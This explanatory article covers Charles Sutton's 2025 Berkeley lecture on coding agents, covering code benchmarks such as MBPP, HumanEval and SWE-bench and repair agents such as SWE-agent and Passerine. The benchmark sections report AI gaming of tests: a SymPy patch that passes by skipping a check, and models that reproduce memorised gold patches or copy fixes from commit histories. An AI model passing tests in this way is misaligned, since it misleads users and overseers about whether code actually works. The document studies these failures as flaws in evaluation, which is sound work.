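# Charles Sutton's 2025 Berkeley lecture on coding agents and AI for vulnerability detection

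## The March 2025 lecture and Sutton's definition of an agent

On 3 March 2025, Charles Sutton, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, on coding agents and their use in vulnerability detection, the search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A coding agent is an LLM that can also open and edit files, run programs and read the results.

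The lecture was the fifth of twelve in Advanced LLM Agents, a course that Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence also opened to the public online. In *Join Me in UC Berkeley's RDI Advanced LLM Agents MOOC*, James Thompson described Monday livestreams from January to April 2025 and a certificate for people who took weekly quizzes and joined a project track. The three parts of Sutton's lecture covered coding agents, AI for computer security, and LLM agents for computer security.

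Two attendees published notes on the lecture. *Coding Agents and AI for Vulnerability Detection* records Sutton's definition of an agent, but the rest is unfinished. *Coding agents for vulnerability detection*, from May 2025, briefly covers all three parts of the lecture, with small errors that can be corrected from the original papers. Neither set of notes has a separate list of open problems or discusses AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), but both are too brief to rule out that Sutton mentioned these topics.

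### Sutton's part in the work he presented

Sutton studied computer science and philosophy as an undergraduate and finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2007. He did postdoctoral work at Berkeley and became a Reader in machine learning, roughly an associate professor, at the University of Edinburgh. Much of his research applies machine learning to programs and programming, and his software engineering papers have won two distinguished paper awards from the ACM, the main professional society for computing. He writes on his Google staff page, *Charles Sutton*, that he joined the company in January 2018 and is particularly interested in applying deep learning to "huge code bases".

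Sutton helped produce some of the work he taught. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP, a set of 974 short Python exercises that Sutton used in the lecture as an early example of how to test code-writing models. He is the last of the paper's eleven authors. According to its note on contributions, he gave high-level advice, fine-tuned the models on MBPP (trained them further on examples from it) and did much of the writing. Later that year he co-authored *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen et al., 2021), in which models wrote out intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. He also belonged to the team behind Big Sleep, an agent that searches for security flaws. Project Zero (2024), Google's vulnerability research group, named him among sixteen contributors when it announced the first flaw the agent found in widely used software.

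Sutton worked on MBPP and Big Sleep himself, and he also presented Passerine, a coding agent that his employer built for its own code. These ties gave him knowledge an outside reviewer would lack, but also a stake in how the work looked. The original papers and later tests by other groups are better evidence than the lecture of how well these systems perform.

### "Multi-turn LLMs with tool use"

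In 2025, people who built LLM systems still disagreed about what an agent was. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, once collected 211 definitions on Twitter and had a model sort them into 13 groups. Sutton defined LLM agents as "multi-turn LLMs with tool use", according to the unfinished notes, *Coding Agents and AI for Vulnerability Detection*.

Each part of that phrase depends on how a language model produces text. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. One of these is added to the text, and the process repeats. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. A turn is one stretch of the model's output, after which outside input, such as a person's reply or a program's output, is added to the context.

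A tool call is model output in an agreed format that ordinary software can recognise as a request, such as one to open a certain file. Separate software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context. Nathan Lambert calls this software the harness in the RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*.

Sutton listed four benefits of this arrangement. The first, which the attendee wrote down as "dynamic computation time," is that harder problems can receive more computation. The scratchpad paper contains the reasoning behind this. A model with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of processing before it produces a token, so if it has to answer at once, a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one. If it writes k intermediate tokens first, it makes about k + 1 passes through the network before the answer begins, instead of one. To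 add 29 and 57, the model of Nye and colleagues first wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 and a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. A longer sum takes more lines and so gets more computation. The model can also refer back to the intermediate results it has written.

Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily as they grew larger. The researchers also had a model predict the output of small artificial Python programs. After fine-tuning, it got 20% right when it answered directly and 41.5% when it first wrote out each line executed and the value of every variable. Extra tokens make more computation possible, but a model has to learn to use them, so the benefit depended on training data. After fine-tuning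 on only 374 MBPP exercises, the scratchpad model predicted 5% of outputs correctly and the direct one 10%. The scratchpad model did better on these human-written programs only after the researchers added more training examples, including programs the model had generated.

An agent extends the same idea over many turns and also gets outside information, which it could not get by reasoning alone. This was the second benefit on Sutton's list, and the example in the notes is an agent that runs its code and writes different code depending on the output. In earlier work that Sutton co-wrote, Austin and colleagues found that even their best models were generally unable to predict a program's output for a given input, including for programs that solved exercises the models could solve. An agent that can run the program doesn't need to predict its output.

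The same paper contains an early version of the multi-turn part. When people gave the model short hints in plain English about what was wrong with its code, the share of problems it solved rose from 30% to 65% over four turns. In an agent, error messages and test results replace the human hints. These are often less helpful than a person's explanation of the mistake, since an error message may only show where the program stopped. The experiment therefore supports the use of feedback more than it supports the use of tools to provide it.

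The third benefit, the ability to test hypotheses, combines the first two. The model writes down a guess about the cause of a problem, chooses a tool call to test it, and uses the result to decide what to do next. In a Big Sleep run that Google Project Zero published, a test input failed because it relied on a module that the program did not include. The model then identified the missing module and proposed searching for a built-in one to use instead. A model that answered in a single turn could not have discovered the problem.

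The last item on the list was the ability to take actions, which means an agent can change a file as well as describe the change. This makes its mistakes more harmful, because a wrong edit stays in place and later steps build on it. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang warned of compounding errors for this reason and advised developers to test agents extensively in sandboxes, closed environments where a mistake does no lasting damage.

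### What the definition plays down

According to the attendee's notes, Sutton's definition puts less weight on planning, chain of thought, and systems of several agents. The notes add that chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, can count as a special case of dynamic computation time. The scratchpad results show why. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more computation on the question, but it uses no tool and learns nothing new about the world, so it has only one of the four benefits.

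A later survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes chain of thought from scratchpads more finely than Sutton needed to. It describes chain of thought as producing intermediate values one after another, and a scratchpad as keeping them in a workspace for later steps to reuse. It also points out that a scratchpad does not constrain or check the move from one step to the next. If the model writes down the wrong carry in an addition, every later line can be consistent with the error and the answer will still be wrong. Running a program gives a result that does not depend on the model's reasoning, which is a good argument for including tools in the definition and leaving out chain of thought.

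Planning and multiple agents are optional in a similar way. A model can write a plan and revise it in later turns without a separate planning component. Several models with different roles may divide a task, but one model with tools is already an agent by Sutton's definition. In the fuller notes, *Coding agents for vulnerability detection*, he lists planning and chain of thought among the ingredients of SWE-agent, the first software repair agent he described.

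Sutton's definition leaves open who decides what happens next. Schluntz and Zhang used this question to distinguish agents from workflows. They reserved the word "agent" for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", and used "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has set the path in code. They considered workflows more predictable on well-defined tasks, and agents suited to problems where the number of steps can't be predicted.

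The difference affects which systems count as agents. Under "Coding Agents", the fuller notes list a design called Agentless, in which ordinary Python code fixes the order of the steps and calls the model when needed. In Anthropic's terms, that would be a workflow. Sutton may have included it as an alternative to agents rather than an example of one, but the notes are too short to tell. The notes do show that he discussed control by the model and control by code as two design options, so he was aware of the distinction even though he left it out of his definition.

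### The agent loop

The basic procedure is short. In the fuller notes, *Coding agents for vulnerability detection*, it has three repeating steps: the model generates text from the record of the run so far, the system runs whatever tools that text calls for, and the tools' output joins the record. The loop ends with success, an error or a timeout. In symbols, if c is the context at turn t, a is the text the model writes and o is the output of the tool, then

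c(t+1) = c(t) + a(t) + o(t)

where the plus sign means that one text follows another, and c(0) is the description of the task with any instructions. The full record of a run is its trajectory.

The model's parameters normally stay fixed during a run, so anything it has learned about the task has to be in the context. The earlier steps of the conversation act as a short-term memory, as Willison points out, but they also take up space. The 2021 model that Nye and colleagues used for Python had a context window of 1,024 tokens, of which it could generate at most 512. They could score only 212 of MBPP's 500 test exercises because the line-by-line records of the others did not fit. A single file from a real project can be longer than that window.

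Readers need four more terms to follow a coding agent at work. A repository is the folder that holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. A patch is a set of changes to those files. A unit test is a small program that runs one part of the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A verifier is any automatic check of whether an answer is right; for a patch, it is usually a collection of unit tests.

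In an invented example, a user of an online shop reports that the last page of search results is missing when a search finds 45 items and the shop shows 20 per page. The agent starts with this report and access to the repository. In its first turn, the model writes that the number of pages is probably calculated wrong, and calls a search tool for the word "page". The search returns a function named page_count. The model opens the file and finds that the function divides the number of items by the page size and rounds down, which gives 2 pages for 45 items instead of 3.

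To check its guess, the model writes a unit test that expects 3 pages for 45 items. The test fails with the result 2, which supports the guess. The model then edits the function to add 1 after the division and runs all the tests in the repository. The new test passes, but an older one now fails because the function returns 3 pages for 40 items, which should fill exactly 2. The test output enters the context, and in the next turn the model replaces its edit with a division that rounds up. The function now returns 3 pages for 45 items and 2 for 40, so every test passes and the agent submits the patch.

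A model that had to answer in one turn might have stopped at the first edit, which fixed the reported case but broke another. The older test exposed the mistake, and the extra turn gave the model a chance to fix it. If the first edit had been right, the run would have ended sooner and cost less.

The tests don't cover a search that finds nothing, for which the repaired function returns 0 pages. If the shop needs one empty page to display the message "no results", the patch is wrong, even though it passes the tests and the agent has reported success.

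## Measuring code-writing models, 2021 to 2026

Researchers score code-writing models by running tests, much as the agent in the online shop checked its own work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Sutton began with two benchmarks from the summer of 2021, MBPP and HumanEval, then turned to SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real software projects.

### MBPP and HumanEval

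Austin and colleagues built MBPP by asking crowdworkers who knew basic Python to write a short problem, a function that solves it and three tests. One problem asks for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Its tests check that the function returns false for 70 and 23, and true for 73, since the reverse of 73 is 37 and 2 × 37 − 1 = 73. The model receives the description and the tests and must write the function. The median reference solution is five lines long.

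The largest model in the study, with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of the test problems. A problem counted as solved if any of 80 attempts passed. Some failures came from flaws in the problems, such as a request for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle" with no further detail. The researchers checked and edited part of the set by hand, which left 426 cleaner problems. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the score rose from 63% to 79%.

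OpenAI researchers made HumanEval at about the same time. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes its 164 problems, which have an average of 7.7 tests each. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main website for sharing code, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list.

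Codex, a GPT model further trained on GitHub code, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. The 59.6% result on MBPP is not comparable with the 28.8% on HumanEval because it allowed 80 attempts per problem instead of one.

Both groups ran the code instead of comparing its text with a reference solution. Correct programs can look very different from one another, and changing a single character can make a correct program wrong. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a standard measure of text similarity.

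### How pass@k works

The number of attempts affects the score so much that researchers include it in the score's name. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to sample k answers for each problem and record a 1 if any passes and a 0 otherwise.

That method is noisy. If a model's true pass@5 is 0.8 on every problem, a single draw of five answers scores either 1 or 0 on each problem, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Over 164 problems, the average has a standard error of 0.4/√164, or about 3 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

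Chen and colleagues reduced the noise by drawing more answers than they needed: n = 200 per problem, for values of k up to 100. If c of the n answers are correct, the question becomes how often a random choice of k of them would include a correct one. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k answers from n. Of these, C(n−c,k) contain only wrong answers. The estimate for one problem is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

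and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are C(10,5) = 252 possible choices, of which C(7,5) = 21 contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. It is unbiased because any five of the ten independent answers are as good a sample as five fresh ones, and the formula averages over every such choice.

Using the observed success rate c/n = 0.3, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is estimated as 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 0.832. This method gives estimates that are too low on average, because c/n is only an estimate of the true success rate p. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

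The attendee's notes, *Coding agents for vulnerability detection*, are slightly imprecise on this point. They describe the "naive estimator" as the percentage of answers that pass, which is pass@1. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on training models to write code in several programming languages, still uses the formula as its primary metric.

Pass@k rewards varied answers. If a model gives the same answer to a problem every time, its pass@100 equals its pass@1. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures. A model that solves every problem one time in ten scores 10% on pass@1 but over 99.9% on pass@100. According to the notes, Sutton connected this with the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best known one. Chen and colleagues saw the effect when they varied the temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens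 more likely to appear when it is raised. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which answer is right. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. When the researchers picked one of the 100 answers without running the tests, using the model's highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%, so most of the gain from extra attempts depended on having a verifier.

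Sutton told the class that both benchmarks had become too easy by 2025. Fried (2025), in *Agents for Issue Solving*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that an openly available model with 70 billion parameters scored 76.2% on HumanEval+, a version with more tests. The problems had also been online for years. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the HumanEval and MBPP problems most similar to models' training data and those least similar. Common problems may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

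### SWE-bench

On GitHub, an issue is a message that reports a bug or asks for a feature, and a pull request is a proposed set of changes for the project's maintainers to accept or reject. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned pairs of issues and pull requests into tasks in *SWE-bench*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and filtered them in two steps.

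The first filter kept pull requests that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files, which suggests that the contributor had written a test for the problem. For the second filter, the researchers split each pull request into a test patch, which changed the tests, and a gold patch, which changed the rest of the code. They applied the test patch to the old code and ran the tests, then added the gold patch and ran them again. They kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing and there were no installation or runtime errors. This left 2,294 tasks.

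A model receives the issue text and the old code, but not the tests or the gold patch, and must write its own patch. With that patch applied, the tests that the gold patch fixed must pass, and so must the tests that passed before, which check that existing features still work. The median task has 51 tests of existing features, but only 40% of tasks have more than one test of the fix itself.

These tasks are far larger than a five-line function. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, while the average gold patch changes 33 lines in one or two files. Most of the code didn't fit in a model's context window, so the researchers used a keyword search to choose which files to include. The best model in the original tests, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. When the researchers gave it only the files that the gold patch had changed, it solved 4.8%. Finding the right code was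 therefore a large part of the difficulty, but far from all of it. Each model wrote its patch in one go, without searching further or running anything, so none of them was an agent.

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company selected them. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. They removed tasks whose tests demanded details that the issue did not mention, whose issue text allowed several readings, or whose tests could fail because of how the computer was set up. All three faults make models look worse than they are. Removing these tasks does not address tests so weak that a wrong patch passes, which make models look better than they are.

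### Sutton's objections and the later evidence

According to the notes, Sutton thought SWE-bench's strengths were that its tasks were real, difficult and less noisy. The last point probably referred to SWE-bench Verified. He objected that issue texts differ in style from what users type, tests are an inexact check on solutions, and public code may be in the models' training data. He also objected that some commits (saved sets of changes) do two or three things at once, and that every benchmark is useful only until its answers leak.

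By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in half a year. To check whether flawed tasks explained the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks. OpenAI had chosen tasks on which a model struggled, so this rate does not apply to the other 362. But the 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and if no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, close to where progress had slowed.

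Many of these faults were tests that rejected correct patches. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named get_annotation. That name does not appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. About 35% of the audited tasks had tests that were too strict in this way.

The notes cover only the opposite error, in which wrong code passes the tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured this error for three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. The researchers ran all of each project's tests on the patches that had passed the benchmark, and 7.8% failed.

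They then had a language model write new tests that would pass with the gold patch and fail with the agent's, or the reverse. Under these tests, 29.6% of plausible patches behaved differently from the gold patch. Such a patch can still be correct, because an issue can have more than one reasonable solution. They inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimated that about 11% of all plausible patches were incorrect, and that these had raised the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points.

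One of the wrong patches shows how this happens. SymPy, a mathematics library, refused to create certain points and complained of imaginary coordinates when there were none. This happened only when the user had turned off automatic evaluation. The gold patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so the complaint disappeared, but SymPy now accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates. The benchmark had no test for that case. Sutton's objection was correct, and the audit adds that the tests err in both directions. (A crash, which Big Sleep uses as its verifier, is more exact.)

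One SymPy task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues with the same function. The task description covers only the last issue, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. Of the audited tasks, 18.8% had tests for behaviour not specified in the description.

Early evidence on leakage was reassuring. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, for example, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. By 2026, however, OpenAI had found signs of leakage in three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used another model to question each of them over as many as 15 turns per task, and all three reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from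 little more than a task's identification number.

Memory also helped models pass unfair tests. One task from Django, a framework for building websites, requires a parameter called edit_only that the task description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have appeared around Django 4.1, which is correct, and included it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI did not estimate how many points of the overall score came from memory.

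The objection about style is harder to test because newer benchmarks change many things besides the wording. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) introduced 100 tasks that working engineers wrote as change requests. The median request has 148 words, fewer than the average of 195 in SWE-bench, but the median solution changes 471 lines. The bugs that Google collected to test Passerine also differ from those in SWE-bench. These comparisons support the broader worry that SWE-bench is unrepresentative, but they don't show how much the style of its issue texts contributes.

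### What replaced SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety also moved its tracking from Verified to Pro in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which reports that the public part of Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages.

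SWE-Bench Pro had much the same faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so outside checks matter. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reported a separate audit of the whole public set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. This was a new kind of leak, since a model without tools could not have looked there.

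Some laboratories kept using the old scores. Ganhotra points out that Anthropic reported results on the SWE-bench family for Claude Opus 4.7, with a footnote about possible memorisation. By late 2026, other benchmarks had taken over much of their role. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets command-line tasks, among the headline results. The main table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) has five coding benchmarks, none of them Verified or Pro. In that table, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 65.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 47.3% on FrontierCode 2.0.

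Some of the new benchmarks address Sutton's objections. ExpertCrowd-SWE keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private to limit leaks. Before release, its makers checked that each reference solution received full marks and the unchanged code received none. Nearly half the tasks also include other patches, some lazy or deliberately deceptive, that the grader has to classify correctly. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. These scores are low partly because Pigott selected tasks that are difficult for current models.

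Outsiders can't inspect the tasks in a private benchmark for the faults that OpenAI found in Verified and Pro. Ganhotra makes this complaint about the internal benchmarks that laboratories now report beside public ones, and argues that every score should come with a record of how people checked the benchmark. Private benchmarks can also be very small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes one with only ten tasks, which use code licensed from companies. The top model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%.

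Rankings also vary by benchmark. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, where all models ran in the same harness, Fable 5.1 scored 17 points below GPT-6 Astra. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where each model ran in its own developer's harness, Fable 5.1 led 70 to 67. The tasks also differed, so the harness may not explain the reversal. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* provides a closer comparison. In February 2026 the research group upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits, then reran key models on the benchmark. The same models scored significantly higher.

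## Agents that repair software, 2024 to 2026

A harness can raise or lower a model's score because it determines which tools the model has, what feedback it gets and, in some designs, what it does next. Sutton compared five systems that repair software. According to *Coding agents for vulnerability detection*, he called control dynamic when the model chooses the next step and procedural when ordinary code does. Dynamic control is more flexible, which may help with harder problems. Procedural control avoids mistakes with tools, but it works only if the developers already know a good order for the steps.

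### SWE-agent

SWE-agent leaves every step to the model. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need their own interface. The Linux shell, the usual text interface for running programs, has commands with dozens of options, and many commands print nothing when they succeed. People can skip irrelevant output, but a model has to process every token, and distracting text can make its work worse. The researchers therefore designed an agent-computer interface, a set of commands and feedback messages for models.

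The model searches with find_file, search_file and search_dir. If a search has more than 50 results, the system shows none of them and suggests a narrower query. The open command displays 100 numbered lines of a file, and scroll_up, scroll_down and goto move this window. The model can create a file, use edit to replace a range of lines, and use submit to hand in its patch. It can also run ordinary shell commands.

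Yang and colleagues wanted simple actions that got a lot done in one step, short but informative feedback, and guardrails against common mistakes. The edit command combines these principles. One call can replace many lines, and the system displays the new code. A linter, which checks code without running it, blocks edits that would introduce serious errors, such as wrong indentation. According to the attendee's notes, the prompt should also lead the model towards patterns it learned in the later stages of its training.

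SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench (12.47%), at an average cost of $1.59 per solved task. The previous best was 3.8%, from a model that received relevant files and wrote a patch in a single step. The notes give the earlier record as 1%, perhaps because GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.31% with that method.

The researchers also tested how much of the gain came from the interface. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of tasks with SWE-agent and 11% with only a shell. Removing SWE-agent's edit command lowered the score to 10.3%, removing the linter lowered it to 15%, and displaying whole files instead of 100 lines lowered it to 12.7%. One percentage point is three tasks, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

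A tool designed for people could make the model solve fewer tasks. When the search tool showed matches one at a time, as many code editors do, the model often went through every match and used up its budget. It solved 12% of tasks with this tool, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool.

Mistakes also tended to lead to more mistakes. In just over half of the runs on the full benchmark, the linter rejected at least one edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while failed ones took 21 on average. Yang and colleagues therefore doubted that a larger budget would help much.

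### Agentless

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether software repair needed an agent. They thought the models of the time misused tools, struggled to choose among too many possible actions and carried early errors into later steps. Their program always runs localization, repair and validation in that order, and the model never chooses the next step.

In localization, the model first uses the issue text and a tree of the repository's file names to pick suspicious files. The program adds files whose contents resemble the issue and keeps the top three. The model then sees only the headers of the classes and functions in those files and selects the relevant ones. Finally, it reads their full code and chooses where to edit. The program samples this last choice four times.

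For each of the four sets of locations, the model writes ten patches, 40 in total. It also writes tests meant to reproduce the bug, and Agentless selects one that detects the bug in the old code. Agentless keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests and then, if possible, those that pass the new test. It submits the most common remaining patch, ignoring differences in spacing and comments. This vote lets Agentless benefit from many samples without access to the benchmark's hidden tests.

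With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at $0.70 per task. This was the best result among the open-source systems in the comparison, although one closed commercial product reached 43%. *PatchPilot* (2025) criticizes the fixed order because Agentless cannot revise its diagnosis if the candidate patches fail validation.

### AutoCodeRover and RepairAgent

Sutton placed AutoCodeRover between dynamic and procedural control. In *AutoCodeRover* (2024), Zhang and Fan describe two loops that always run in the same order. The first finds the relevant code and the second writes the patch, but the model makes its own choices within each loop.

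One task asked for a Django error message to include the invalid value a user had entered. The issue named the class ModelChoiceField, so the model searched for it. The result listed two methods the issue had not mentioned, to_python and validate. The model read both and found that to_python produced the error. In the second loop, another agent wrote the patch. This agent can try up to three times if a patch has the wrong format or does not fit the code.

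In the paper, the patch writer receives the whole search history, so the two loops do less to keep irrelevant information away from it than the notes indicate. The search commands save more space, for example by returning an outline of a class instead of all its code.

With GPT-4, AutoCodeRover solved 19% of SWE-bench Lite in a single run, at $0.43 per task. Over three runs it solved 78 tasks at least once, and the researchers checked the patches by hand and found correct ones for 51 of these tasks. It failed on 23 tasks that SWE-agent solved, mainly because the model called search commands that did not exist, the kind of tool mistake that made Xia and colleagues wary of agents.

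*RepairAgent* (Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel, 2024) limits the model's choices in a different way, using a finite state machine, a small set of named states with rules for moving between them. The agent starts by trying to understand the bug. When it states a hypothesis, it moves on to collecting information, and when it proposes a patch, it moves to trying fixes. If it discards the hypothesis, it returns to the start. Each state allows only some of the 14 tools, but the model chooses among the allowed tools and decides when to move on.

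The researchers added the states because the model had often acted without a clear purpose. In a test on 100 bugs, the full system fixed 21 at a total cost of $16. Without the state machine, it fixed 14 at a total cost of $31 and often proposed a patch before gathering any information.

RepairAgent correctly fixed 164 of the 835 Java bugs in the Defects4J benchmark. It used GPT-3.5 and about 270,000 tokens per bug, which cost 14 cents. The score is not comparable with SWE-bench scores, because every Defects4J bug comes with a test that exposes it. By default, the researchers also told the agent which lines to change. In a sample of 100 bugs, it fixed 21 with this information and 16 when it had to rely on an ordinary bug-locating tool. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) uses RepairAgent to test whether better diagnoses help agents fix bugs.

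### Passerine and Google's bugs

Public benchmarks could not show whether such agents would work on a company's private code. Rondon, Wei and colleagues built Passerine to test this in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025). Sutton was not a co-author.

Passerine is a simple agent under dynamic control. It has five commands: cat displays a file, code_search searches Google's code, edit changes lines, bazel builds the code and runs tests, and finish ends the run. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro without extra training for repair. The researchers ran it 20 times on each bug, for up to 25 steps per run.

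They tested it on 178 bugs that Google's developers had already fixed. People had reported 78 of them, and automatic tools had reported the other 100. Half of the machine reports came from sanitizers, checks inside a program that make it stop and report errors such as misuse of memory. The other half were about tests whose results depended on the order in which they ran.

A plausible patch passes the tests for the bug. A valid patch also does the same thing as the developers' fix, as judged by the researchers who read it. The table gives the share of bugs for which at least one of the 20 runs produced such a patch.

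| Source of the report | Bugs | Plausible patch | Valid patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Test-order checks | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| All machine reports | 100 | 73% | 43% |
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |

Test-order bugs account for 22 of the 30 machine-reported bugs that had a plausible patch but no valid one. The check for these bugs ran the tests only in the order that had caused the failure, so a patch could pass without removing the tests' dependence on order. The tests for human-reported bugs were stricter, and only six of those bugs had a plausible patch but no valid one.

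Passerine did better on machine reports partly because these usually include instructions for reproducing the problem. It often began these runs with the tests, whereas on human reports it began by searching for the right code. Among runs that produced no plausible patch, it edited the right file in 53.8% of those on machine reports and 3.5% of those on human reports. In one run, the model tried to request more details from the user with a print command that did not exist.

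Rondon and colleagues compared a broader sample of 2,000 Google bugs with those in SWE-bench. They counted words in the reports that looked like names from the code, which give an agent something to search for. Only 18% of Google's reports contained at least two, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench. Google's fixes also touched more files, and only about 40% were under 100 lines, compared with almost all of those in SWE-bench. Google's code was in several languages, including Java and C++, while SWE-bench's was only in Python.

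The 178 test bugs were easier than this broader sample. The researchers had left out bugs with fixes of 150 lines or more, screenshots in the report, or tests that required a name the agent could not have known. OpenAI later found this last problem in SWE-bench Verified. Passerine's scores therefore apply to bugs that suit an agent, and are weak evidence of how many of all Google's bugs it could fix.

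### Equal compute and missing tests

The notes list two objections under SWE-agent. The first is that agents use 5 to 10 times as many tokens to get the same output, so a fair comparison should give every system the same amount of computation. Results on SWE-bench Lite from Xia and colleagues and from Zhang and Fan support this token estimate.

| System | Model | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
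|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 18.0% | 245,000 | $2.51 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% | 498,000 | $2.53 |
| AutoCodeRover, one run | GPT-4 | 19.0% | 37,000 | $0.43 |
| AutoCodeRover, three runs | GPT-4 | 26.0% | 112,000 | $1.30 |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 78,000 | $0.70 |

With GPT-4o, SWE-agent used 6.4 times as many tokens as Agentless, partly because the model in an agent loop rereads the record of earlier steps at every turn. If the record starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per turn, the model reads a total of 55,000 tokens over 10 turns and 210,000 over 20. SWE-agent reduces this growth by shortening every tool output except the last five to a single line.

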